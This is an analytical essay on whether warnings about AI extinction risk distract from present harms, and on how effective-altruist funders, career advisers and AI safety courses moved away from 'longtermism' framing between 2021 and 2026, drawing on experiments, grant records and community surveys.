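In June the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A Washington Post article the following week called existential risk from AI "purely hypothetical". The paper *Big bang, low bar* quotes both and disputes the Nature editors' argument. A committee of Britain's House of Lords made the point more mildly, saying that catastrophic risks were less likely but couldn't be ruled out, and that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks, disinformation and child abuse material. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports the committee's view and objects, on behalf of the global South, that wealthy countries are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

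The objection predates the letters, though they gave more people a reason to make it. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo raised a similar concern in *Nature* in 2016. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, published the year before the pause letter, reports interviews in which experts worried that stories about superintelligence distracted the public.

Torres and Gebru later grouped longtermism with transhumanism, effective altruism and four other movements under the acronym TESCREAL, and treated fear of extinction from AI as a product of these movements. Torres restated the case against longtermism in Current Affairs' *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023), an interview published in the same month as the extinction statement. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* accepts that the label can help outsiders follow the history, but criticises Torres for writing as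 if anyone who holds one of these beliefs holds them all, when an effective altruist can believe that advanced AI is dangerous without accepting transhumanism.

Bostrom, Ord and many early funders were indeed longtermists. But their worldview doesn't determine whether the warning is true, any more than the worldview of Yglesias's hypothetical malaria researcher determines whether the parasite exists. It does affect how much to trust an advocate's sense of urgency. A longtermist can find a 0.1% risk urgent when listeners with other values would not, which is a reason to ask advocates for their estimate and how they reached it.

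Torres's fear of extreme measures had also shifted from longtermist theory to people warning of extinction from AI. This objection applies to the near-term argument better than the charge of neglect does. The prospect of eight billion deaths within a few years would be enough to tempt someone to justify violence, without any calculation about the Virgo Supercluster. Critch had recognised this risk, and supported Nanda's approach only if it did not lead to extremism.

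*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the distraction argument premise by premise. One premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the investment and the spread of AI then made more people worry about existential risk. Another premise is that this talk gives technology executives a prominent role. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation could distract from present harms, but questions whether they owe their prominence to talk of extinction. It also points to agreements by which OpenAI restricted what people could say about harms of every kind, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to use talk of one kind of harm to hide another.

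These replies show that the premises mostly lack the evidence they need, but not that they are false. Researchers can test the part about attention.

### Three experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI's existential risks makes people less concerned about its immediate harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They assigned participants to read five headlines with short summaries about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to a control group that read none. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

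Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. As one would expect, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third studies.

If the headlines about existential risk also distracted people from immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, their readers' ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed.

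| Rating of immediate harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1–5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| AI's capability of causing them (1–10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After a correction for the number of tests, only the increase of 0.18 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, the only result that suggested distraction, narrowly missed significance. It didn't recur in June, when the sample was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one. The published June figures are compatible with anything from a fall of roughly 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4. A small distraction effect is still possible, but a large one is unlikely, at least immediately after people read a few headlines.

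In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. The two kinds of worry seem to coexist, which fits polls showing that most Americans are concerned about almost everything to do with AI. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes was careful to say that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* is less careful, and takes the study to show that the common claim that long-term risks distract from present ones "simply is not true".

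The study can't support so general a conclusion, because a participant can rate both extinction and bias nine out of ten. But an editor has only one front page, a legislature can hold only a limited number of hearings, and a foundation that gives $10 million to one cause can't give it to another. Many of the critics were worried about these institutions. Nature's editors wanted action to contain present risks, and the House of Lords committee was talking about policymakers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, accepting that the experiments count against a simple story about individuals but saying they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

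Five headlines are also few compared with years of coverage, and the participants were paid members of an online panel, not journalists or lawmakers. A better test of the institutional claim would count news stories, hearings and grants on subjects such as discrimination by AI, before and after the extinction statement, and compare any change with what the growth of AI alone would lead one to expect. That comparison would be difficult because ChatGPT increased interest in every kind of AI risk at about the same time. Existential risk certainly reached governments. According to *Big bang, low bar*, people discussed it in the White House and Downing Street before Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. That does not show that present harms received less attention or funding as a result, though critics still say they did. *WHO and artificial intelligence*, published in November 2025, describes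 the criticism as sustained.

### The public case in 2026

Some of the organisations that critics accused of distraction now campaign on present harms too. In February 2026 Hardin's employer, the Future of Life Institute, launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation called "Protect What's Human". In March a coalition of conservative, progressive and civil society groups issued "pro-human" principles for AI, which the institute publicised, and Florida directed its state agencies to work with the institute on protecting families from harmful AI companions. Trippenbach and colleagues had recommended roughly this strategy of starting from jobs and children. Campaigning this way weakens the charge that people who fear extinction must ignore everything else, though a suspicious critic could see it as another change of message for the sake of appeal, like the one Torres described over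 climate change.

The shorter forecasts of late 2026 let advocates put the danger much closer than Alexander did, but they also bring back MacAskill's concern about reputation. Advocates who warn about the next few years can be embarrassed sooner than Alexander, whose 2022 warning covered most of a listener's remaining life, or anyone who relies on a calculation about the next million years. If nothing happens within those few years, the risk may still have been high, but many people will probably remember the warning as a false alarm.

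## How funders changed their names and pitches

The largest funder of AI safety work removed "longtermism" from its programme names in 2023, the same year that the pause letter and the extinction statement appeared without mentioning future generations. Funders have to explain themselves to grantees, donors and job applicants, so they have left a fuller record of their reasons than the people who drafted the letter and the statement.

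| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy replaces "near-termist" with "Global Health and Wellbeing" |
| February 2022 | The FTX Future Fund opens |
| August 2022 | Longview Philanthropy's Longtermism Fund opens |
| October 2022 | Founders Pledge opens a Global Catastrophic Risk Fund |
| November 2022 | FTX and the Future Fund collapse |
| 2023, by September | Open Philanthropy's "Longtermism" portfolio becomes "Global Catastrophic Risks" |
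| November 2023 | The Longtermism Fund becomes the Emerging Challenges Fund |
| October 2025 | Open Philanthropy's AI programme becomes "Navigating Transformative AI" |
| November 2025 | Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | The Emerging Challenges Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund close |

### How Open Philanthropy divided its work

In 2021 Open Philanthropy promoted Alexander Berger to run the organisation with Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders. Karnofsky kept AI, pandemics and efforts to recruit people who wanted to protect the long-run future. Berger took global health, farm animal welfare, scientific research and several other causes. Staff had called Berger's half "near-termist", but Karnofsky wrote in *Open Philanthropy’s New Co-CEO* that the word wrongly implied a lack of concern for future generations. The organisation renamed that half "Global Health and Wellbeing"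 and kept "longtermist" for the other.

The word "longtermist" described how Karnofsky's team chose grants as well as what the grants were for. The team judged a grant by how much it raised the probability of "a very long-lasting, positive future", while Berger's team counted gains in health or wellbeing. Karnofsky's team also accepted weaker evidence, and expected that some of its key premises wouldn't become clear for decades. A grant to prevent an engineered pandemic might have passed either test, but Open Philanthropy had put such grants in its longtermist half, whose name suggested the benefits were far in the future.

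### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund used the same language when it opened in February 2022. In the announcement, its team said they wanted to improve "humanity's long-term prospects" and thought they could give away up to $1 billion that year. Most of the money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, who had gone into trading to give away what he earned. The chief executive was Nick Beckstead, whose dissertation was often quoted by critics of longtermism, and MacAskill was also on the team.

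By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. The largest share, $34 million, went to effective altruism, followed by $30 million to biological risks and recovery from catastrophes, and $20 million to AI. According to Fortune (2022), the Centre for Effective Altruism received $13.9 million in all, and $15 million went to Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and listed MacAskill and Beckstead as advisers.

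FTX collapsed in November 2022, and it emerged that the company had defrauded its customers. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues told grantees that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grant commitments. Some organisations never received money they had planned around, and others had to give money back.

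Open Philanthropy's available assets also fell by about half during 2022, largely because Moskovitz owned so much stock in Meta, Facebook's parent company. It paused most new longtermist commitments in November while it worked out how much more selective it had to be. Karnofsky (2023) described the method in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. Staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants Open Philanthropy had made in the previous 18 months, along with some by FTX-linked funders, and sorted them into tiers. They then compared the cost of funding everything down to a given tier with what they could spend each year if the money had to last 20 to 50 years.

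About 40% of Open Philanthropy's recent longtermist grantmaking, by value, met the new standard, and another 30% would qualify under some conditions. Karnofsky's central estimate of the qualifying share was 55%. He stressed that the rest hadn't been bad grants. He also expected longtermist spending to stay level or rise, because so many good projects now had no other funder.

FTX's effect on longtermism's reputation is harder to measure. Bankman-Fried had presented his fortune as a means of improving humanity's future, and two of the philosophers most closely associated with longtermism had helped him spend it. Berger later wrote that Bankman-Fried had come to illustrate a "reckless, maximizing strand" of effective altruism. A former colleague of Bankman-Fried's, commenting on the resignation statement, disagreed that the ideas were to blame. He remembered Bankman-Fried as someone who thought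 rules didn't apply to him and who seemed more interested in power than in doing good. He also admitted that his opinion of Bankman-Fried had been among the lowest at the firm.

### From "longtermism" to "global catastrophic risks"

At Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky was still writing about "longtermist" funding on 30 January 2023, eleven weeks after the resignations. By 29 September, when Open Philanthropy (2023) advertised more than twenty jobs, it had renamed the portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks". It had also changed one team's name from "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" to "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building".

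During the hiring round, a reader asked about the name change in Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), a question-and-answer session on the EA Forum. Staff replied that people don't need "a long-termist philosophical stance" to work on risks from AI or biology. They had picked the new name from a few candidates after a survey. They said it wasn't a sharp break with how they had been working, and they didn't think it implied any specific changes of strategy.

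A few months later, Open Philanthropy gave a slightly different reason. In a footnote to his review of 2023, Berger wrote that risks from AI and biology "aren't only 'long-term' issues", since both could threaten many people's lives in the near future. This was also Alexander's point. The staff answer in October was about who could do the work, which is closer to Nanda's hope for a broad tent.

Although both explanations were new, the 2023 change was partly a return to a name that Open Philanthropy had used before MacAskill coined "longtermism". Staff pointed out in the question-and-answer session that it had called this part of its work "global catastrophic risks" in posts from 2015 and 2018.

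Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate and runs a donation platform, made a similar change around the same time. It renamed one of its cause areas from "creating a better future" to "reducing global catastrophic risks". It wanted a description that suited donors with different values, whether they accepted the future-value argument or the present-lives argument. It was still willing to recommend projects that only a longtermist would support.

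One of its researchers wrote that the change came largely because staff were persuaded by the arguments in several forum posts, including one arguing that people needn't agree about longtermism to work on saving the world. He said that public relations had not been the motive. He himself found longtermism very compelling and was disappointed to see people moving away from it, because he thought it affected which work to prioritize.

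Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, chose the name "Global Catastrophic Risk Fund" in October 2022. That was six months after Alexander's post and a few weeks before FTX fell, so at least one funder's preference for the term was not a reaction to the scandal.

### One fund from opening to closure

The Longtermism Fund is the best case to follow because it began with "longtermism" in its name and several versions of its pitch survive. Giving What We Can started it in August 2022 and asked Longview to choose the grants. They expected longtermism to become much more mainstream once MacAskill's book came out, and wanted to give new supporters a way to act on it. They noted that GiveWell moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and hoped that in the best case the fund could follow a similar path.

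The fund stayed very small by comparison. It had granted a little over $3.5 million from more than 2,000 donors when Longview Philanthropy closed it to new donations in 2026, according to the closing notice, *Emerging Challenges Fund*.

The Longtermism Fund became the Emerging Challenges Fund in November 2023. In *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, Townsend (2023) explained that Giving What We Can had been writing the fund's public reports while also trying to judge whether donors should give to it. To reduce this conflict of interest, it handed the communications to Longview, and the fund changed its name as part of the transition. He said the grantmaking had not materially changed. This explains the handover but not the choice of name, since Longview could have kept the old one.

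The descriptions changed more slowly than the name. In 2024, Giving What We Can still described the fund's purpose in longtermist terms. By early 2026, almost none of those terms remained on its donor page, *Longview Philanthropy*. Longview made its own appeal to EA Forum readers in 2025, in *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF*.

| When | What the fund was for | Whose description |
|---|---|---|
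| August 2022 | Improving the long-term future | Longview and Giving What We Can |
| 2024 | To "safeguard the long-term future of humanity" | Giving What We Can |
| Late 2024 | Safeguarding the long-term future, and "global security risks from emerging technologies" | Giving What We Can |
| November 2025 | "Global catastrophic risks from emerging technology such as AI" | Longview Philanthropy |
| Early 2026 | "Global security risks from emerging technologies" | Giving What We Can |
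| Closing notice, 2026 | "Extreme risks from emerging technologies" | Longview Philanthropy |

Smaller edits also moved away from longtermist language. In 2024 Giving What We Can told donors that Longview looked for "the most impactful longtermist organisations", and by 2026 it had deleted the word "longtermist". But another answer on the same page still said that donations would free other funders' money for "other longtermist projects". In the closing notice, Longview wrote that it had launched the fund in 2022 to support work on extreme risks from emerging technologies, and did not mention the fund's original name.

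The later pitch also described nearer dangers, so someone who cared only about people alive today could agree with all of it. Longview told donors that the next decade would bring challenges the world was unprepared for, such as AI-assisted biological attacks and strain on democracy.

Longview's 2024 grants suited this pitch. Of the roughly $1.3 million it listed on the EA Forum, $733,000 went to six European civil society groups helping to draft the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. Longview chose them because any donor could understand the case for the work, and because groups with many small donors would look more independent. These grants don't show that Longview's aims had changed, because the fund had planned from the start to favor easily understood projects for donors who found other longtermist grants too obscure.

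Donors gave the fund $1.5 million in 2025, so a lack of donations doesn't explain its closure. Longview said that a public fund takes a lot of attention and that its own strength is advising major donors. This explanation is credible, because Longview directed more than $50 million in total that year, over thirty times what the public fund raised.

### "Transformative AI" and Coefficient Giving

In its *AI Program Update* of 15 October 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed its AI programme from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI". The old name had led some people to conclude that the organisation opposed AI or even technology in general. Open Philanthropy wanted to correct that impression, leave room for grants that help people realise AI's benefits, and have a shorter name that stated what it was for. It said that the vast majority of its AI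 grants would still be aimed at preventing catastrophes and that it wasn't leaving any area.

In a version for LessWrong readers, which included more about the danger, Open Philanthropy wrote that it still found human extinction through loss of control "scarily plausible" and that the new name did not reflect a change in its views on how likely this was. It also mentioned an interest in work on "better futures", meaning efforts to improve the future in ways other than preventing disaster. In 2022, MacAskill had given the same concern as a reason for preferring longtermism. The programme's possible scope had therefore moved a little closer to longtermism, even though its new name was further from the word.

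Open Philanthropy as a whole became Coefficient Giving a month later. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) traces the decision to a leadership meeting in February 2025 and explains it without mentioning longtermism. Outsiders thought of Open Philanthropy as the staff of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, but it had begun advising other donors. People also confused it with better-known organisations, and staff felt that "Open" no longer fitted because they no longer published notes of nearly every conversation. A naming agency proposed "Coefficient", in which "co" stands for collaboration and "efficient" for cost-effectiveness.

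### What changed beyond words

Open Philanthropy's grants didn't rise sharply when it dropped the word "longtermism". In his review of 2023, Berger wrote that spending on catastrophic risks hadn't increased much yet, and that most of the expansion had been in staff. The organisation planned to roughly double its spending on these risks over the next few years if it could find good enough projects. It was also cutting its support for GiveWell's recommendations to $100 million a year.

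Berger's reasons for the planned increase were mostly about opportunities. FTX had left a funding gap, AI had become more prominent, and the number of projects that met the higher standard had been growing by around 50% a year. None of these reasons required Open Philanthropy to change its mind about how much future people matter.

The large increase came later. In *Open Phil’s GCR team is growing*, published in November 2025, Rosenfeld and maura (2025) expected grants for AI and biosecurity to total well over $500 million that year, more than 60% above 2024, which implies about $300 million in 2024. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety alone roughly doubled from 2024 to 2025. If these figures are comparable, AI accounts for most of the growth in 2025. A label that covers pandemics as well as AI can't explain why AI got so much of the new money.

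The test for choosing grants seems to have stayed the same. In January 2023 Karnofsky wrote that funders would ideally estimate each grant's value for the long-run future, perhaps using the reduction in the risk of existential catastrophe as a rough proxy. Later that year staff said that the new name implied no specific changes of strategy, and in 2025 the organisation repeated that it wasn't changing how it evaluated AI grants. Counting only people now alive would have required a different test, because saving a remnant of humanity is worth far less if future generations don't count.

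A donor who read only Berger's footnote might not realise this. Lifland objects to advocates giving a reason other than their own, and that objection could apply here. But Berger wrote that these "aren't *only*" long-term issues, which is consistent with both reasons.

Longview's staff have also kept longtermist aims under other names. A commenter on the 2025 appeal worried that Longview's Digital Sentience Fund would neglect the far future. The grantmaker in charge answered that his goal for the fund was to make the long-term future go well if there is no AI takeover.

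In a June 2024 post on the EA Forum, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures would leave a handful of smaller causes, which made up less than 5% of its yearly grants, and would by default stop entering new ones. Grantees lost funding because of this decision, but it didn't change any programme's name.

### Why the names changed

Open Philanthropy renamed itself "Coefficient Giving" partly to attract other donors. In the announcement, Berger called partnerships with other funders "a key reason" for the decision (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The organization had directed more than $100 million from donors besides Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025. This motive explains the earlier decision to drop "longtermism" less well, because the organization says it began working seriously with other donors in 2024, after it had dropped the term. The Chronicle of Philanthropy also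 reported that the outside money, more than $300 million over about two years, had gone mostly to global health. Global health donors had little reason to care what Open Philanthropy called its work on AI.

The collapse of FTX may partly explain the name changes. Open Philanthropy and Longview both dropped the word within about a year of the collapse, but funders openly give FTX as a reason only for changes in their budgets, not in their names. Berger's review also shows that his organisation had become more worried about appearances. He regretted not objecting to a grant for Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford, because critics had turned this "effective altruist castle" into a symbol of hypocrisy. A funder with such worries might well prefer a name that didn't remind people of Bankman-Fried, and might also prefer not to say so. This is a guess about motives, though, and Founders Pledge's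 choice and the denial from Giving What We Can's researcher both count against treating FTX as the full explanation.

There is better evidence that arguments like those of 2022 had some influence. Giving What We Can credited forum posts that made the same case, and Open Philanthropy gave reasons similar to Nanda's and Alexander's. Neither fact proves that those two posts had any effect. Open Philanthropy already had an older name it could return to, and its staff could have noticed without the posts that many colleagues weren't longtermists. The public tests in which "longtermism" did badly can't have prompted the change, since Rethink Priorities published them a year later, with some of the funding coming from Open Philanthropy.

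Faster AI progress made those arguments easier to accept. Calling AI a threat to people alive today is much more natural when people use systems like ChatGPT every day than when most forecasts put the danger decades away. Faster progress also created new projects to fund, so it explains the growth in spending better than the other three explanations do. The funders cite it too, though more often to explain what they fund than what they call it.

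The Long-Term Future Fund shows that a funder's name can reveal little about its reasons for working on AI risk. Alexander had complained about the fund's name, among others, but it kept that name through the FTX collapse and until it closed. Between 2017 and 2026 it made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its departing head wrote that its remit was broadly longtermist but that in recent years it had mostly funded work on AI risk. He and his colleagues closed it because they wanted to do other things and because many more funders had entered the field. They didn't pass on the name because they thought a new team should earn its own reputation.

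The successor is the Transformative AI Fund. Its managers at EA Funds base their appeal on the next few years. They expect wealth from AI companies to bring far more money into philanthropy, and before it arrives they want to help start organisations that can use it. They will also consider a few grants for longer-range questions such as digital sentience. For now, they will support work on pandemics or nuclear weapons only where it involves AI, so donors who want to protect the long-term future from nuclear risks that don't involve AI will have to give elsewhere.

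## How recruitment changed

A student who joins an AI safety group today can finish its introductory course without a session on longtermism. In 2021, many students came to AI by joining an effective altruism group at their university, taking an introductory course that covered longtermism before AI, and then looking for career advice, often from 80,000 Hours. In *EA Survey 2022*, 58% of respondents named 80,000 Hours as important in getting them involved in effective altruism, 44% named personal contact and 37% named groups.

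### Where the moral argument sits

Students at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania ran one such course, the Swarthmore Effective Altruism Society's *Introductory Fellowship*, in autumn 2021. It began with poverty, cost-effectiveness and animal welfare. Week 4 was about longtermism, with roughly 90 minutes of required material, including a talk by MacAskill and the opening of *The Precipice*. In week 5 the organisers introduced existential risk "as a consequence of the force of longtermist arguments explored last week". Ten of that week's 70 required minutes were specifically about AI, less than half the time given to pandemics. The course ended with career planning in week 8.

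Students who found week 4 unconvincing would therefore have encountered AI risk as a consequence of a view they had just rejected, which was Nanda's complaint. Some courses had even more philosophy. EA Munich planned a fellowship with three weeks on longtermism, future people and population ethics before covering AI in the fourth.

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports these groups, revised its suggested course in mid-2022. Its staff wrote on the EA Forum that they had devoted about half of the material to general principles, 30% to longtermism and existential risk, and 10% each to animal welfare and global health. They also changed the order so that students read about extinction risks first. The next chapter, *What could the future hold?*, introduced longtermism as a view that "can bolster" the case for reducing some of those risks.

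This was close to what Nanda and Lifland recommended, but AI still came after longtermism. The *Introductory Fellowship* at Williams College, which followed the new order, covered pandemics as its example of an existential risk in week 4, longtermism in week 5 and AI in week 6. The Centre's staff didn't explain the new order, so it isn't clear whether the posts by Nanda and Alexander a few months earlier influenced it. When staff updated the course again, they made mostly small changes, according to *Request for public input the EA Handbook*.

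A course on AI risk without the moral philosophy existed before Nanda's post. In 2021 the local group EA Cambridge ran AGI Safety Fundamentals, whose latest cohort had about 150 participants. The AI researcher Richard Ngo outlined its curriculum on the EA Forum that autumn. The core readings started with what artificial general intelligence is and when it might arrive, including a summary of Cotra's forecast. They then covered how AI systems might acquire dangerous goals. No week was about longtermism. But an effective altruism group ran the course and Ngo advertised it on the EA Forum, so many participants had probably encountered the moral argument elsewhere.

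The AI courses later moved further from the movement. Reynolds writes in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* that BlueDot, an organisation spun out of EA Cambridge, was offering the alignment course by early 2023. By October the Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) was giving group organisers separate curricula for AI alignment and AI governance. MAIA, a student group at MIT, runs a course called *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) that covers forecasts, misaligned goals, ways AI could cause a catastrophe, safety techniques and law, and finishes with careers.

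| Course | Longtermism | AI | Careers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarthmore, 2021 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 8 |
| Williams, using the 2022 order | Week 5 | Week 6 | Week 8 |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, late 2021 | No session | Throughout | No session |
| MAIA, summer 2026 | No session | Throughout | Last session |

After a course like MAIA's, people often apply to research fellowships such as MATS, where they work on a project with an experienced mentor. People can follow this route without ever joining an effective altruism group.

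A course that drops its session on longtermism can still cover topics that longtermists care about. MAIA's session on threats includes "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose control of society to AI systems, perhaps without any mass killing. Published outlines also don't record what participants say about why a catastrophe would be bad.

### A separate field

By 2023 leaders of effective altruism organisations were debating whether to build AI safety as a field of its own instead of recruiting for it through the movement. Rethink Priorities asked attendees about this at the 2023 and 2024 Meta Coordination Forums, meetings for leaders of the movement's main organisations and projects. The 25 who answered in 2024 strongly agreed that AI safety should include many more people who aren't into effective altruism. They also favoured separate student groups at the top 20 universities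 and thought that most outreach about AI should leave out effective altruist ideas.

Their answers to these questions hadn't changed significantly since 2023, though with samples this small, only a large change would have shown up. Their support for promoting AI safety more than other effective altruist ideas had fallen by over a point on a seven-point scale, but Rethink Priorities warned that the organisers had invited different people.

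The argument for separation is much like Nanda's argument for a broad tent, and the argument against it resembles MacAskill's warning about promoting means instead of goals. The 2024 respondents favoured separation, but on average they also agreed that some of the movement's principles should be a core part of AI safety, though many were neutral. One of these principles is scope sensitivity, which means caring more about a harm the more people it affects.

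These leaders would also have given longtermist causes 45% of the movement's resources, about twice the share they would have given to either present-day people or animals. Lifland's point about honesty could therefore apply to them if they steered students towards particular jobs for the sake of the distant future without telling them that this was the reason.

### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

80,000 Hours decided in March 2025 to put its main effort into helping people work on advanced AI. Bowerman (2025) wrote in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that companies might plausibly develop artificial general intelligence by 2030. The organisation had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so the decision was about how to use its staff rather than which problem to rank first.

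The website version, 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), says the organization made this change because AGI could arrive much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier, the risks are large, and few people have worked on them. 80,000 Hours also thought it could help more people influence the technology in the limited time before laws and norms are fixed.

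It kept its old articles online but greatly raised the bar for new ones on topics unrelated to AGI. It also planned to do little or no research into careers in other areas, and less to build the effective altruism movement. Staff acknowledged that the bet might not pay off. In early 2026 they changed "by 2030" to "within the next decade", because they now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030.

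None of these reasons depends on whether the lives at stake are present or future. 80,000 Hours answered "No — not at all" when asked whether its values had changed. It still aims to do the most good "over the long term", and it still considers concern for future generations very useful for thinking about the problems that powerful AI may bring. The decision is evidence that staff expected powerful AI to arrive sooner, but not that they had given up longtermism. It could still affect recruitment a great deal, because so many people had entered effective altruism through 80,000 Hours. Readers who want to work on global health will now find more new material about AI than about global health.

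### What people in the field believe

Most evidence about the motives of people already in the field comes from surveys of causes, and their results seem to conflict. In spring 2024 AE Studio, a technology company that does alignment research, surveyed about 250 active effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and donated $40 to charity for each eligible response.

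AE Studio reported on the EA Forum that the effective altruists found global health and animal welfare more promising than AI risk, which they rated 3.84 out of 5 on average. They had expected the community as a whole to rate it 4.43. They also had a slightly negative opinion of the movement's shift towards longtermism, although they had predicted a positive one.

David Moss of Rethink Priorities objected that the community was divided, not lukewarm, and that its most engaged members did favour longtermist causes. *EA Survey Cause Prioritization* reported that in 2022, 47% of highly engaged respondents gave their highest priority only to a longtermist cause and 13% only to a neartermist one, compared with 26% and 31% of less engaged respondents. AE Studio replied that nearly all of its own respondents were highly engaged, since they spent more than five hours a week on a cause. Moss then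 found that people who worked for effective altruism organisations or directly on a cause also rated AI and biosecurity highest, so engagement alone can't explain the disagreement.

The wording of the questions probably explains some of the difference. A person can call every cause "very promising", but the Effective Altruism Survey asks how much of the available resources each cause should get, which makes people think about trade-offs. "Promising" can also suggest something small with room to grow, so someone might find animal welfare more promising than AI safety and still want AI safety to get more money.

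AE Studio kept people who worked on technical alignment out of its effective altruist group because they had their own survey. This removed some of the people most likely to give AI risk a high rating. If those excluded had made up a fifth of the group and had all rated it 5, the average would have been 4.07 instead of 3.84. The exclusion also makes the respondents' predictions look worse than they were, because respondents were guessing the views of the whole community and AE Studio compared their guesses with the views of only part of it.

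*EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, by Pedersen and Moss, reports the latest Effective Altruism Survey, which had about 1,850 responses. AI risk and global health tied for first, with about 70% of respondents rating each a top or near-top priority. Highly engaged respondents wanted 39% of resources to go to longtermist causes, compared with 30% among the less engaged. On average, respondents were neutral about the longtermist claim that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, but their answers formed two clusters, one agreeing and one disagreeing.

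Between 2022 and 2024, respondents gave AI higher priority, while agreement with that claim fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. This is consistent with more people supporting AI work for reasons other than longtermism. But the change in agreement was tiny, and different people may have answered each year.

A commenter asked why anyone still treated AI as a longtermist cause when so many people expected it to be dangerous within ten years. Moss replied that people who gave AI a higher priority also put much more of their budget into longtermist causes. That is weak evidence of their motives, because that part of the budget was labelled "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", and someone who feared only for people now alive would have had good reason to put AI there. Moss's better evidence is that people who agreed that the long-term future matters most also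 tended to give AI a higher priority. Still, this correlation doesn't show that longtermism led them to AI, and many supporters of AI work may have disagreed with such a strong claim about the future.

None of these surveys included a question about whether people work on AI for the sake of future generations or of people alive now. AE Studio found that alignment researchers valued compassion somewhat less, and liberty somewhat more, than the other effective altruists did, but both values are consistent with either argument. The Effective Altruism Survey also increasingly misses people who enter AI safety through separate groups, since they may never see it.

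### What happened to the recruits

Nanda expected a simpler argument to keep people who would otherwise leave, and MacAskill expected recruits without longtermist goals to drift away if the danger seemed to recede. There is very little evidence on either prediction.

ChatGPT made far more people interested in AI after 2022, so any growth in AI safety courses since then wouldn't show that dropping longtermist philosophy brought in more people. Effective altruism has also grown. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 25% more people engaged with the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes in 2025. Nobody seems to have compared enrolment or drop-out rates in similar courses with and without a session on longtermism.

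It is also unclear whether the newer route attracts different people. The alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed were mostly under 30, 84% were men, and about 55% called themselves politically progressive. The effective altruists it surveyed were mostly over 30, 60% were men, and about 80% were progressive. But the two groups do different kinds of work, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of how people entered the field. Technical research might attract young men however organisers justified it, and many of the researchers may have come through effective altruism.

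There is just as little data on whether recruits stay. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that the vast majority of 61 respondents to an AGI Safety Fundamentals survey said their next step would be to look for a job, internship or fellowship. These answers cover only plans, and the analysis doesn't separate people by their reasons for joining. There seem to be no published figures on how many recruits are still in the field several years later, broken down by whether longtermism or a more immediate fear brought them in.

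The same is true of the work they choose. We have some reason to expect a difference, because the two arguments give different weight to problems such as permanent dictatorship or the treatment of digital minds. Swarthmore's organisers included an optional talk on risks of extreme suffering in the distant future, and MAIA's outline has nothing similar. People can't choose to work on a problem they haven't heard of, though they may well hear of it later.

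One writer feared that people focused on AI safety would forget the wider aim of doing good. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours agreed that there were "some concerning signs", but said she had also met people in AI safety who questioned whether the field's usual priorities were best for the world.

Course organisers could get better evidence with little extra work. They already divide participants into small discussion groups, so they could randomly assign half the groups a session on longtermism, then check a few years later who still works in the field and on what.
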